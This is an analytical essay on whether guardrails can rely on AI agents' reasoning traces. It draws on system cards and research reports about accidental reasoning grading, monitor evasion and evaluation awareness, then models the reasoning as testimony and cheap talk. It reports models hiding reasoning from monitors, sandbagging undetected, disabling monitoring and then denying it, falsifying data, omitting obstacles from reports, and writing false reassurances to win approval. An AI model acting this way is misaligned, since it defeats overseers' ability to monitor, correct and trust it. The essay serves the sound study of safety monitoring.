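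In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found the problem in several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, several versions of its Instant models and two smaller models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training runs in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

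OpenAI found no clear sign of damage. Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the rewards the grader gave. The models' monitorability scores on Guan and colleagues' tests stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on Instant's score. Further experiments, nearly all of which put pressure on more samples than the accident had, did not change the properties of the traces that the researchers measured.

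OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, whose reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. He wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. His remaining concern is about effects too narrow for these measurements to detect.

The grader comparison can miss small effects. OpenAI found that graders who saw the trace agreed with graders who didn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If those two disagree in 3% of cases, which is the reviewer's guess, the comparison wouldn't reliably detect an effect where seeing the trace changes the verdict in 1% of cases.

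The monitorability score has a different gap. The reviewer imagines that the model mentions a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected runs, and that the grader marks it down only in those, which would be 15 runs in every million. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its traces stayed otherwise the same, and the score wouldn't change. Training at this scale is so large that even 15 runs in a million might exceed the amount used in most published experiments on obfuscation.

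The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this sort. Even if it did, he expects that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a damaging action when the model attempted one. The bigger problem would be that the developer understood less about what the model wants. This is somewhat reassuring for a guardrail, which has to judge single actions, but if the guardrail took its starting estimate from the developer's safety report, that estimate would reflect the developer's incomplete understanding.

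Redwood Research considers OpenAI's post very reasonable if readers give the company the benefit of the doubt, but not convincing to someone who suspects it of choosing evidence that favours it. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because spillover from the outputs and transcripts from older models could easily matter more.

More disclosure would help outsiders judge such cases. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report five indicators, which cover access to the traces and architecture, readability, faithfulness, detection and the benefit of reading the trace. All five describe the finished model and its monitors. They don't include the share of training in which a grader could see the reasoning, which is how people learned of both accidents. If measurements made after training can miss a narrow effect, a record of what the graders saw would also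 be useful.

### When the guardrail supplies the pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic could fix their errors by hiding the reasoning traces from their graders. A guardrail that reads reasoning can create the same pressure even if nobody deliberately ties it to a reward. Training the agent with the guardrail switched on is enough.

Suppose the coding agent from the server example gets one point for freeing up space and nothing if the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail again blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 5%. If the agent writes that it hasn't looked for a backup, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm and blocks the deletion. If it writes that a backup exists, the estimate is 1% and the deletion goes ahead. If a backup exists half the time, an agent that checks and reports truthfully will average half a point, while one that always writes "a backup exists" will get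 the full point every time. Training would therefore reinforce writing that sentence whether or not it was true.

The monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment could only lower the agent's score, so the agent gained by leaving things out of its reasoning. A guardrail that lowers its estimate of harm in response to reassuring reasoning also gives the agent a reason to invent that reasoning, which is worse than omission. Bengio worries that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator, and ordinary training would teach it to exploit this one even without a clever adversary.

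The developer can remove the incentive to disguise harmful reasoning by changing what the reward measures. In a simulated server, the developer can tell whether the company would have lost its data and penalise that loss. An agent that deletes the only copy then scores badly even if its reasoning falsely claims that a backup exists. This works only for harms that the simulation can detect, and many harms that operators fear are hard to simulate.

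Another option is to remove the reward for succeeding dishonestly. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training environments to discourage behaviour such as destructive clean-ups. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the task. In the earlier comparison, this would remove the 0.35 points that tampering added, so the model would gain nothing by tampering covertly.

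Selection has a similar effect, even without any reward. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the ones its guardrail rarely blocks. Two versions are safe, 16 misbehave and write about it openly, and two misbehave but write clean traces. If the guardrail depends heavily on the traces, the company will keep four versions, two of them unsafe. Only two of the original 18 unsafe versions wrote clean traces, but both of the remaining unsafe versions do, so the guardrail's miss rate would be far higher on the versions the company keeps than in tests on all 20.

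Anthropic tries to limit this feedback by not training directly against its training monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors it uses after release. When one of these finds a problem, staff look for the cause and build a separate, simple test that reproduces the problem. They try fixes against that test, using training data from a third source, and keep the original monitors for checking the result. The company acknowledges that some information still reaches training, because people act on what the monitors find.

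Models seem to get much better at hiding bad behaviour from a monitor when they get more feedback from it. To test its training monitor, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to detect them. With one attempt, detection fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor rated about 40% of the hacks as less than severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor, because Anthropic does not train its models against it. An operator whose guardrail explains every block and lets the agent try again would create conditions closer to that test.

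Keeping a monitor out of training protects it against tricks that work only on that monitor. It gives less protection if the agent has stopped writing incriminating reasoning, because every monitor reads the same text. After any training or selection that involved the guardrail, a fall in blocked actions could mean that the agent behaves better or that it writes less about behaving badly. Operators can tell which only from evidence outside the trace, such as whether the backup existed and whether the files were still there afterwards. They need to collect this evidence from the newly trained agent, because the miss rate measured on the old one may no longer apply.

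## How well can current agents control what their reasoning shows?

An agent can mislead a guardrail through its reasoning only if it can control what it writes while it thinks. Suppose the coding agent in the server example knows that no backup exists and wants to delete the customer records anyway. It would have to keep that knowledge out of its trace, or write that a backup exists, and still complete the task. An agent that cannot avoid a single word in its reasoning when a user asks it to would probably fail at this. Its trace may contain mistakes, but there is little reason to suspect that the agent worded it to mislead. An agent that can control its reasoning may write that a backup exists only because it expects someone to read the trace.

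Controllability is how well a model can shape its own reasoning trace when told to. A model with this ability may not be inclined to use it unless asked, and even a model with that inclination may rarely hide anything in everyday work. Researchers have measured the ability much better than the inclination or the actual concealment.

### The CoT-Control tests

In March 2026, researchers at New York University, University College London, the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about how to write the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a model may have to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, write only in lowercase or add a given word to each sentence. The score is the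 share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that models' scores for following instructions about their reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10%. The same models did better when told to control their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation, it used the word several times, noted the slip in its trace and then used the word four more times.

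Stronger models also more often wrote in their reasoning that they had to obey a constraint, even when they were told not to mention it. If an agent with this habit tried to hide the missing backup, it might write that it must not mention it, and any monitor could catch that.

Larger open-weight models had more control, while longer reasoning and harder problems reduced it. Control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is encouraging because it suggests that training models to reason better also makes their reasoning harder to disguise. The Decoder reports that telling models about a monitor raised their control scores by at most four percentage points. Optimising prompts increased control, but the gains barely carried over to new kinds of instruction.

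OpenAI found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled only 0.3% of its traces at a length of 10,000 characters. But the CoT-Control researchers had not tried to train a model to do better. They also could not explain why the scores were so low, so nobody could say whether the next generation of models would score as low.

### Astra's control over its reasoning

Six months later, the scores were much higher. OpenAI reports that on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions that OpenAI reported and for all eight types of instruction. In its own test, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra obeyed the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

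These figures depend heavily on length, since a longer trace gives the model more chances to fail. Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, so GPT-5.4's 0.3% comes from traces at least twice as long as those behind Astra's 60.9%. The two figures are therefore not comparable. The institute also found that Astra's control weakens significantly as its reasoning gets longer.

Much of this control would not help an agent deceive anyone. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while it solved a physics problem. It did so throughout, but the whole calculation was still readable, so a guardrail would lose almost no information. In another example, Astra had to answer a history question while thinking about anything other than the question. It described a sunlit desk with a mug on it, then gave the right answer. A guardrail could not use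 that reasoning to determine how Astra reached its answer. However, the question only required recall, so Astra had no working that it needed to write down.

OpenAI does not know why Astra has so much more control. It found that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that its graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that a change in architecture isn't the cause. Control rose along with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model that doesn't need its trace as working memory can fill it with something else. If so, a guardrail should rely on the trace least for easy tasks, such as deleting a directory.

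### Less revealing without any instruction to hide

OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests on Astra, without asking it to hide anything. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. In two of the tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as Sol's, so its short and empty traces do not explain the whole gap. One of those two tests added a patient's own opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical rationale.

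In the impossible coding tasks, Astra also often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more explicitly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate and is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which the model justifies an action it is already inclined to take. A guardrail that treats such a description as accurate will underestimate the harm, whether or not the agent intended to mislead it.

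Astra's actions and answers, however, were more revealing than Sol's. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI did not find that it was any less intent on hiding them. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

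The UK institute found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases of unclear meaning than its predecessors. Ordinary customers outside OpenAI receive summaries of the reasoning, and in long simulated cyber tasks these were missing for up to 80% of it. A company that built its own guardrail around the summaries might often have only the agent's actions to judge.

### What Astra does when it knows about a monitor

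OpenAI tested whether knowing about a monitor would change Astra's reasoning. Astra rarely attacked targets outside its assigned task on its own, so OpenAI used hacking exercises with a planted target outside the task and told Astra to attack it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, but did not ask it to evade the monitor, the share of attacks caught dropped substantially. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning. When OpenAI explicitly told Astra to hide the attack, the share caught dropped further. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack.

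The middle condition is the best published evidence about whether Astra is inclined to conceal its reasoning, since nobody had asked it to. But OpenAI had told Astra to carry out the attack, so the test cannot show what Astra would do if it chose to misbehave on its own. In a separate test of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, however, telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored made little difference to how often the monitor caught it.

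That test used multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI told the models to do badly, and the accuracy of both Astra and Sol fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor built to detect sandbagging then read each model's reasoning on the questions that the model had got wrong on purpose. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

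The first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system reads the full record, including the actions, but it still caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, under any instruction. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Sabotage leaves more evidence. OpenAI had the models do a real coding task in a reconstruction of its own systems while secretly carrying out a harmful side task, such as disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the reasoning, but it almost never succeeded against a monitor built for this test that saw everything. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was less reliable because Astra sometimes kept it from ranking the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team. The equivalent failure for a guardrail would be to notice the action but underestimate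 its harm.

The deletion script falls somewhere between these cases. The guardrail has access to the command, so the agent cannot hide the deletion. But the harm depends on whether a backup exists, and if the trace is the guardrail's only source of information about that, an agent with good control over its reasoning can hide the fact that there is no backup.

OpenAI also tested whether a model could manipulate its own monitorability score. It told Astra to be more or less monitorable while working on the impossible coding tasks. Astra could make its cheating harder to detect than usual, but not easier. This suggests that it cannot raise its score by reasoning more openly during a test. However, it could reason normally during the test and less openly afterwards, and the score would then overstate how much a guardrail could learn from its traces.

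### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, describes the new model as better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its limits and reports honestly.

The new model also left known obstacles out of its reports to users more often, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that OpenAI is investigating why. This finding does not cover reasoning traces. But if a guardrail asked such an agent to summarise its preparations for a deletion, the agent might not mention that its search for a backup had failed.

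Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the problem and that monitoring the reasoning has little value where it matters, or soon will have little. In September, however, OpenAI had said it was looking for ways to reverse the increase in control and for alternatives such as monitoring a model's internal activity. It also promised not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The September system card gives no figure for that limit, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how close GPT-6.2 Astra is to reaching it.

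### Better behaviour, in tests the model may recognise

OpenAI notes that most of its findings come from tests that included instructions to evade monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no evidence of steganography, which here means hiding necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The company therefore expects the risk to be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

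OpenAI also presents Astra as better aligned than Sol, and its results support this on most tests:

| Test, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its hacking task, without any instruction to | 55.4% | 0% |

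OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra's training could not have included them. In the simulated coding work described earlier, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, although Astra searched for login details more often than Sol did.

Critics reply that good behaviour in a test means less if the model knows it is being tested. Researchers call this knowledge evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate was 0.76% in the real conversations that the simulation was based on.

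Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own scenarios. At a high reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had three days for testing.

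OpenAI tried to correct for the problem by removing the coding tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, but the correction misses any suspicion the models didn't write down, and Astra has more control over what it writes. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the simulated Astra runs with the originals and pick the real one. Sol chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart, but Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

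*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and predicts that Astra will recognise tests more often than Sol and mention them less, because it solves problems with far fewer tokens. That is plausible but hard to test by reading traces, because an agent that recognises a test without mentioning it writes the same thing as one that suspects nothing. In the hacking exercises with the planted target, OpenAI found that Astra often reasoned about how it would be graded. That reasoning seems to have been mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which falls short of recognising the trap.

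An earlier experiment did not rely on written remarks. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic found and suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent a situation as fake or suspicious. The model then voiced its suspicions much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness of the test explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. But a guardrail checks ordinary work, where the model would not get that reminder.

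Evaluation awareness can also make bad behaviour look worse than it is. The UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it believes the environment is simulated, these runs are weaker evidence about what it would do on a live network.

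*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also argues that OpenAI's evidence doesn't justify its confidence that Astra is incapable of steganography. The main evidence is the test in which Astra had to solve hard maths problems secretly and a monitor caught it every time. A failure like this shows inability only if the model was trying its best, and OpenAI's other tests show that Astra can underperform without detection when told to. There is no sign that it did so here, but the result is still better evidence that OpenAI hasn't seen Astra use steganography than that Astra is incapable of it.

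Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge found little progress over GPT-6 Astra, and some scores fell slightly, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suggests that the model recognized some of the tests and held back, whether or not it chose to. This is a guess, and two sets of tests can disagree for more ordinary reasons. But neither the scores nor the reasoning can rule out sandbagging if the model can do it without leaving traces.

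### How often would an agent use this ability?

How much harm a guardrail misses depends on how well agents can hide it and how often they try. Suppose a monitor of the reasoning misses 10% of harmful actions when the agent makes no attempt to hide them, and 90% when it does. The 90% is close to Astra's result in the sandbagging test with instructions to avoid detection, and the rest is invented:

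| Share of harmful actions that the agent tries to hide | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |

The same ability could therefore have almost no effect on the monitor or make it miss half of all harmful actions. The share in the first column is of harmful actions, not all actions, so an agent could misbehave very rarely and still hide most of its misbehaviour. Astra's better behaviour is a reason to start with a lower harm estimate for its actions, but it doesn't show how often Astra hides the harmful ones.

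Nobody has published a good estimate of that share for real work. OpenAI's monitor has never correctly identified a broader misaligned plan outside artificial tests. This is some evidence that such plans are rare, but the company relies heavily on the reasoning traces to find them. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling it "very valid" to worry that models could come to disable or completely evade monitors.

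In the October incident, Astra removed a developer's monitoring and then denied it, but its reasoning still showed that it had thought about the monitoring. Astra could control its reasoning but apparently did not use that ability to hide these thoughts. We can infer little from one such case about how often agents hide things, because investigators who search the traces will mostly find the agents that wrote openly.

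## Should the guardrail treat the reasoning as fact or as testimony?

When an agent writes in its reasoning that a directory has a backup, a guardrail can treat the statement as fact and assume the backup exists. Or it can treat the statement as testimony and estimate how likely the backup is to exist, given that the agent wrote this. The resulting harm estimates can differ by a factor of ten even if the agent is usually right, and by more if the agent is hiding something.

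### What the guardrail observes and what it has to infer

Bengio and colleagues base their 2026 design for the Scientist AI predictor on this distinction between fact and testimony. Before training, a process they call epistemic contextualisation turns all raw data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with details such as the place and date.

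Their example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The predictor learns only that the society's FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. Contextualisation treats a source as a communication act unless there is a strong reason not to. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

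The predictor must still estimate whether the claims are true. Whenever a communication act asserts X, the design requires the predictor to treat "X is true" as a latent variable, an unobserved fact whose probability it infers from what it observes. A component called the Explainer proposes these unobserved facts, and training favours the ones that best explain all the records together. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that even if many people said the Earth was flat, the predictor should not conclude that it is. A group of people with false beliefs would explain the statements better, because that explanation fits everything else we know about the planet.

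In the server example, the guardrail observes that the agent wrote "the directory has a backup". Whether the backup exists and why the agent wrote the sentence are both latent variables. The agent may have checked, guessed, or written it to get the deletion approved. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can at best infer how probable they are.

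The 2026 paper is mostly about training data and does not discuss an outside agent's reasoning. It does say that documents the system imports later must also be contextualised, and that untrusted text, such as a planted instruction to ignore previous instructions, should reach the predictor as something a source said. Treating an agent's trace the same way is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. A trace is text from a known source, and Bengio wants to use the predictor as a guardrail on agents that nobody fully trusts. He also told 80,000 Hours that current models can write nonsense in their chains of thought that people believe, so he is unlikely to want a guardrail to accept those chains as fact.

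If the guardrail receives only a summary of the trace, it has the summarising model's account of what the agent wrote, so it has to allow for mistakes by both the agent and that model.

### The backup claim in numbers

Suppose the deletion has a 0.1% chance of causing harm if a backup exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. When the agent writes that a backup exists, it is right 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and differ from those in the earlier versions of the example.) A guardrail that takes the sentence as fact estimates the harm at 0.1%. A guardrail that takes it as testimony has to average over both possibilities:

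*P(harm | agent wrote X) = P(X | agent wrote X) × P(harm | X) + P(not X | agent wrote X) × P(harm | not X)*

*= 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%*

Nearly all of the 1.09% comes from the one case in ten with no backup. Over 1,000 such deletions, with or without a backup, the trusting guardrail would predict that one causes harm, but about 11 would. With a threshold of 1%, the trusting guardrail would allow all 1,000, while the guardrail that treats the sentence as testimony would block them.

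The sentence is still useful as testimony. Suppose 75% of such directories have backups, and the agent writes the sentence for 60% of the directories with a backup and 20% of those without one. Out of 100 directories, 45 have both a backup and the sentence, and five have the sentence but no backup, so 90% of the directories with the sentence have a backup. A guardrail that ignored the sentence would estimate the harm at about 2.6%, so reading it cuts the estimate by more than half.

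The agent need not be lying in the other 10% of cases. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper about language models, gives the example of a model that says a meeting is at 3 PM although it has no access to a calendar. The statement implies that the model is in a position to know, and the user relies on it. The paper argues that models trained on human feedback do this systematically, because the training rewards politeness to the user whether or not the statement is true. An agent might likewise mention a backup without knowing whether one exists, because a careful-sounding engineer would mention one.

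The guardrail can often tell whether the agent was in a position to know, because the action log shows whether it ran a command that lists the backups. Suppose the claim is right 99% of the time if the agent checked. If it didn't check, the claim is only as good as a guess, and is right for the 75% of directories that have backups anyway. The overall figure of 90% then means that the agent checked in five out of eight cases:

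| How the guardrail treats the sentence | Probability of a backup | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% | 2.6% |
| Takes it as fact | 100% | 0.1% |
| Takes it as testimony | 90% | 1.09% |
| Takes it as testimony, and the log shows a check | 99% | 0.2% |
| Takes it as testimony, and the log shows no check | 75% | 2.6% |

With a 1% threshold, the guardrail can now allow the deletions that followed a check and block the others. It can do this without judging the agent's character, as long as it has a log that the agent cannot edit.

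Treating the sentence as testimony also keeps the guardrail from counting repetition as new evidence. An agent may mention the backup three times in a long trace. If those mentions were independent reports, each would multiply the odds of a backup by three in this example. A guardrail that counted them that way would put the probability of a backup at 98.8% and the probability of harm at about 0.2%, and would allow the deletion. But if the agent merely repeated its first guess, the second and third mentions add no evidence. The same applies when several copies of one model agree with each other.

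### What a strategic liar changes

The calculation assumes that once we know whether the backup exists, we learn nothing more about the harm from the agent's statement that it does. If X is the claim that the backup exists, then P(harm | agent wrote X, X) = P(harm | X), and the same holds when X is false. This is a reasonable approximation for an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but an agent that is careless about checking for backups may also be careless about which files it deletes.

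The assumption fails if the agent wants to destroy the records. The 10% figure describes ordinary deletions without a backup, many of which remove unneeded files. An agent that wants to do damage will choose files that people need, and it will write the reassuring sentence when it deletes them. The 90% figure also comes from ordinary agents, so it doesn't apply to this one.

Suppose 2% of the agents that write the sentence are trying to destroy the records, and their deletions cause harm 90% of the time. The estimate for the other 98% is still 1.09%, so the combined estimate is 0.98 × 1.09% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 2.9%. The lying agents account for more than half of that risk, and the estimate is now higher than it would be if the guardrail had assumed ordinary agents and never read the sentence.

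An agent can also make a true statement as part of a harmful plan. For example, it may correctly write that a backup exists while intending to delete it in the next step. The guardrail therefore needs a latent variable for the agent's aim as well as one for whether the backup exists. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that if the evidence supports a hidden strategic actor, their predictor has to represent that possibility and include it in the harm estimate, instead of settling on a harmless explanation.

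### How many harmful agents conceal?

A guardrail can apply the same idea to a whole trace. In the earlier example, 2% of actions were harmful, and suspicious traces appeared in 60% of harmful cases and 3% of harmless ones. A clean trace lowered the estimated probability of harm to 0.83%. That calculation applied the 60% rate to every harmful case, as if no agent adapted its writing to the reader.

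Now let a share *s* of the agents behind harmful actions write traces that are as clean as those of harmless agents. The rest write as before. Among harmful cases, the probability of a clean trace becomes:

*P(clean | harmful) = (1 − s) × 0.40 + s × 0.97 = 0.40 + 0.57s*

Harmless agents still write clean traces 97% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these harm estimates:

| Share of harmful agents that conceal (*s*) | Harm estimate after a clean trace | Harm estimate after a suspicious trace |
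|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83% | 29% |
| 0.14 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.42% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

If every harmful agent conceals, the trace provides no evidence and the estimate stays at 2%. But a much lower rate of concealment can change the decision. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail should allow an action with a clean trace if *s* is below about 0.14, or one harmful agent in seven, and block it if *s* is higher.

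Because *s* is unknown, the guardrail has to average over its possible values. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to no harmful agent concealing and a 20% probability to all of them concealing. For a single action, this has the same effect as an *s* of 0.2, and the estimate after a clean trace is 1.07%. So the guardrail should block the action even though it assigns only a 20% probability to any concealment. Over many actions, this uncertainty is more troubling than a known *s* of 0.2, because if all harmful agents do conceal, every clean trace is uninformative. Some decision rules guard against that worst case instead of averaging over it.

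### Admissions and reassurances

An agent may write that no backup exists. If this sentence is also right 90% of the time, a guardrail estimates the chance of harm at 10% if it treats the sentence as fact and 9.01% if it treats it as testimony. Allowing for error lowers this estimate by only about a tenth, whereas it multiplied the estimate for the reassuring sentence by 11. When harm is rare, most of the estimate can come from the small chance that a reassurance is false, while a similar doubt about an admission lowers the estimate only slightly. A guardrail that treats testimony as fact will therefore make its worst errors on reassurances.

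Motive adds to this difference. An agent that wants its action to go ahead benefits from a reassurance whether or not it is true, so honest and dishonest agents will both write one. Such an agent gains nothing from admitting to a harmful plan, so the agents that do are mostly ones that aren't tailoring their reasoning to the reader, and a guardrail has less reason to doubt them. In the table, a suspicious trace still raises the estimate from 2% to 18% even if half of the harmful agents conceal their plans, because concealing agents write few suspicious traces.

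Admissions can still mislead, often because the agent is honestly mistaken. It may say there is no backup because it looked in the wrong place, or believe it is breaking a rule that doesn't apply.

An agent can also admit to a risk because it wants the guardrail to block something. Suppose an operator asks an agent to install a security patch that would close a hole the agent intends to use. If the agent writes that the patch might corrupt the database, a cautious guardrail may block the patch and leave the hole open, so the admission doesn't hurt the agent's plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their framework, which assumes that withholding an output is safe. They say that where doing nothing is also risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agentic system needs a safe action to fall back on.

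A minor admission can also make the reassurance next to it more believable. "I haven't tested this script on old files, but the directory has a backup" sounds like a careful engineer. The guardrail should judge each sentence by what the agent would gain from writing it if it were false. Here, the agent might gain some credibility from a false remark about old files, and it would gain approval from a false claim that a backup exists.

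### When talk is cheap

Economists have long studied this kind of problem. They call a message cheap talk if the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a signal to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which part of a range the truth lies in.

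A simple version of their model shows why. An agent knows how risky its action is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The guardrail chooses a level of restriction, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete block. The guardrail does best when the restriction equals the risk, and the agent does best when it is 0.1 below the risk. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restriction and its own best level.

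The agent wants a restriction 0.1 lower than the actual risk, so it cannot credibly report the exact risk. If the guardrail took its reports at face value, the agent would understate every number by 0.1, and the guardrail would learn to add 0.1 back. But the agent can credibly report whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The guardrail then sets the restriction at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the agent wants a restriction of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no preference. It prefers the lower restriction when the risk is below 0.7 and the higher one when the risk is above 0.7, so it reports truthfully.

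As the agent's bias grows, it can send fewer distinct messages that are still informative. Gordon, an economist who has extended the model, restates Crawford and Sobel's result that a biased sender can induce only a finite number of different actions. In the simple version above, even the two-part report fails once the agent wants the restriction to be at least 0.25 lower than the guardrail does. The agent then gives the same report whatever the risk, so the guardrail learns nothing from it.

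If one side gains exactly what the other loses, every equilibrium leaves both sides as well off as if the sender's messages carried no information. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives this result and notes that Thomas Schelling pointed out the difference between common and opposed interests in 1960. The result doesn't always hold when the two sides only rank the outcomes in opposite orders, because they may differ in how strongly they care about each outcome.

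The deletion case leads to something close to babbling even if the agent and the guardrail are not completely opposed. The agent only has to want approval whether or not a backup exists. If reading "a backup exists" is enough for the guardrail to approve, the agent will write it for every deletion, as in the earlier training example. Among deletions with that sentence, 75% of the directories still have a backup, so the estimate should stay at 2.6%. Different wording wouldn't help for long, because every agent that wanted approval would start writing whatever sentence secured it.

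A guardrail will usually face a mixture of agents. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) discusses versions of the model in which some players are not strategic, or in which lying itself leaves a player worse off, to help explain why one equilibrium might arise when several are possible. The concealment model above is a much cruder mixture, in which a share 1 − *s* of harmful agents write without strategy, and the trace remains useful only because those agents write openly.

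### Why the trace is not pure cheap talk

In cheap talk, the message does nothing except influence the receiver. But on a hard task, an agent also uses its reasoning as working memory, so lying about an intermediate result may make it fail the task.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between the extremes of cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Different parts of an agent's trace can fall at different points on this scale.

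The sentence "a backup exists" is close to cheap talk, because the agent can delete the directory just as well without writing it. If the agent also wants to destroy the backups, it may have to work out which of several hundred volumes holds them, and it may need to write down its progress. A false volume name in those notes would lead it to the wrong volume. The output of a command that lists the backups is close to verifiable disclosure, provided the system records it out of the agent's reach. The agent can avoid running the command, or run it on the wrong directory, but it cannot change the recorded output.

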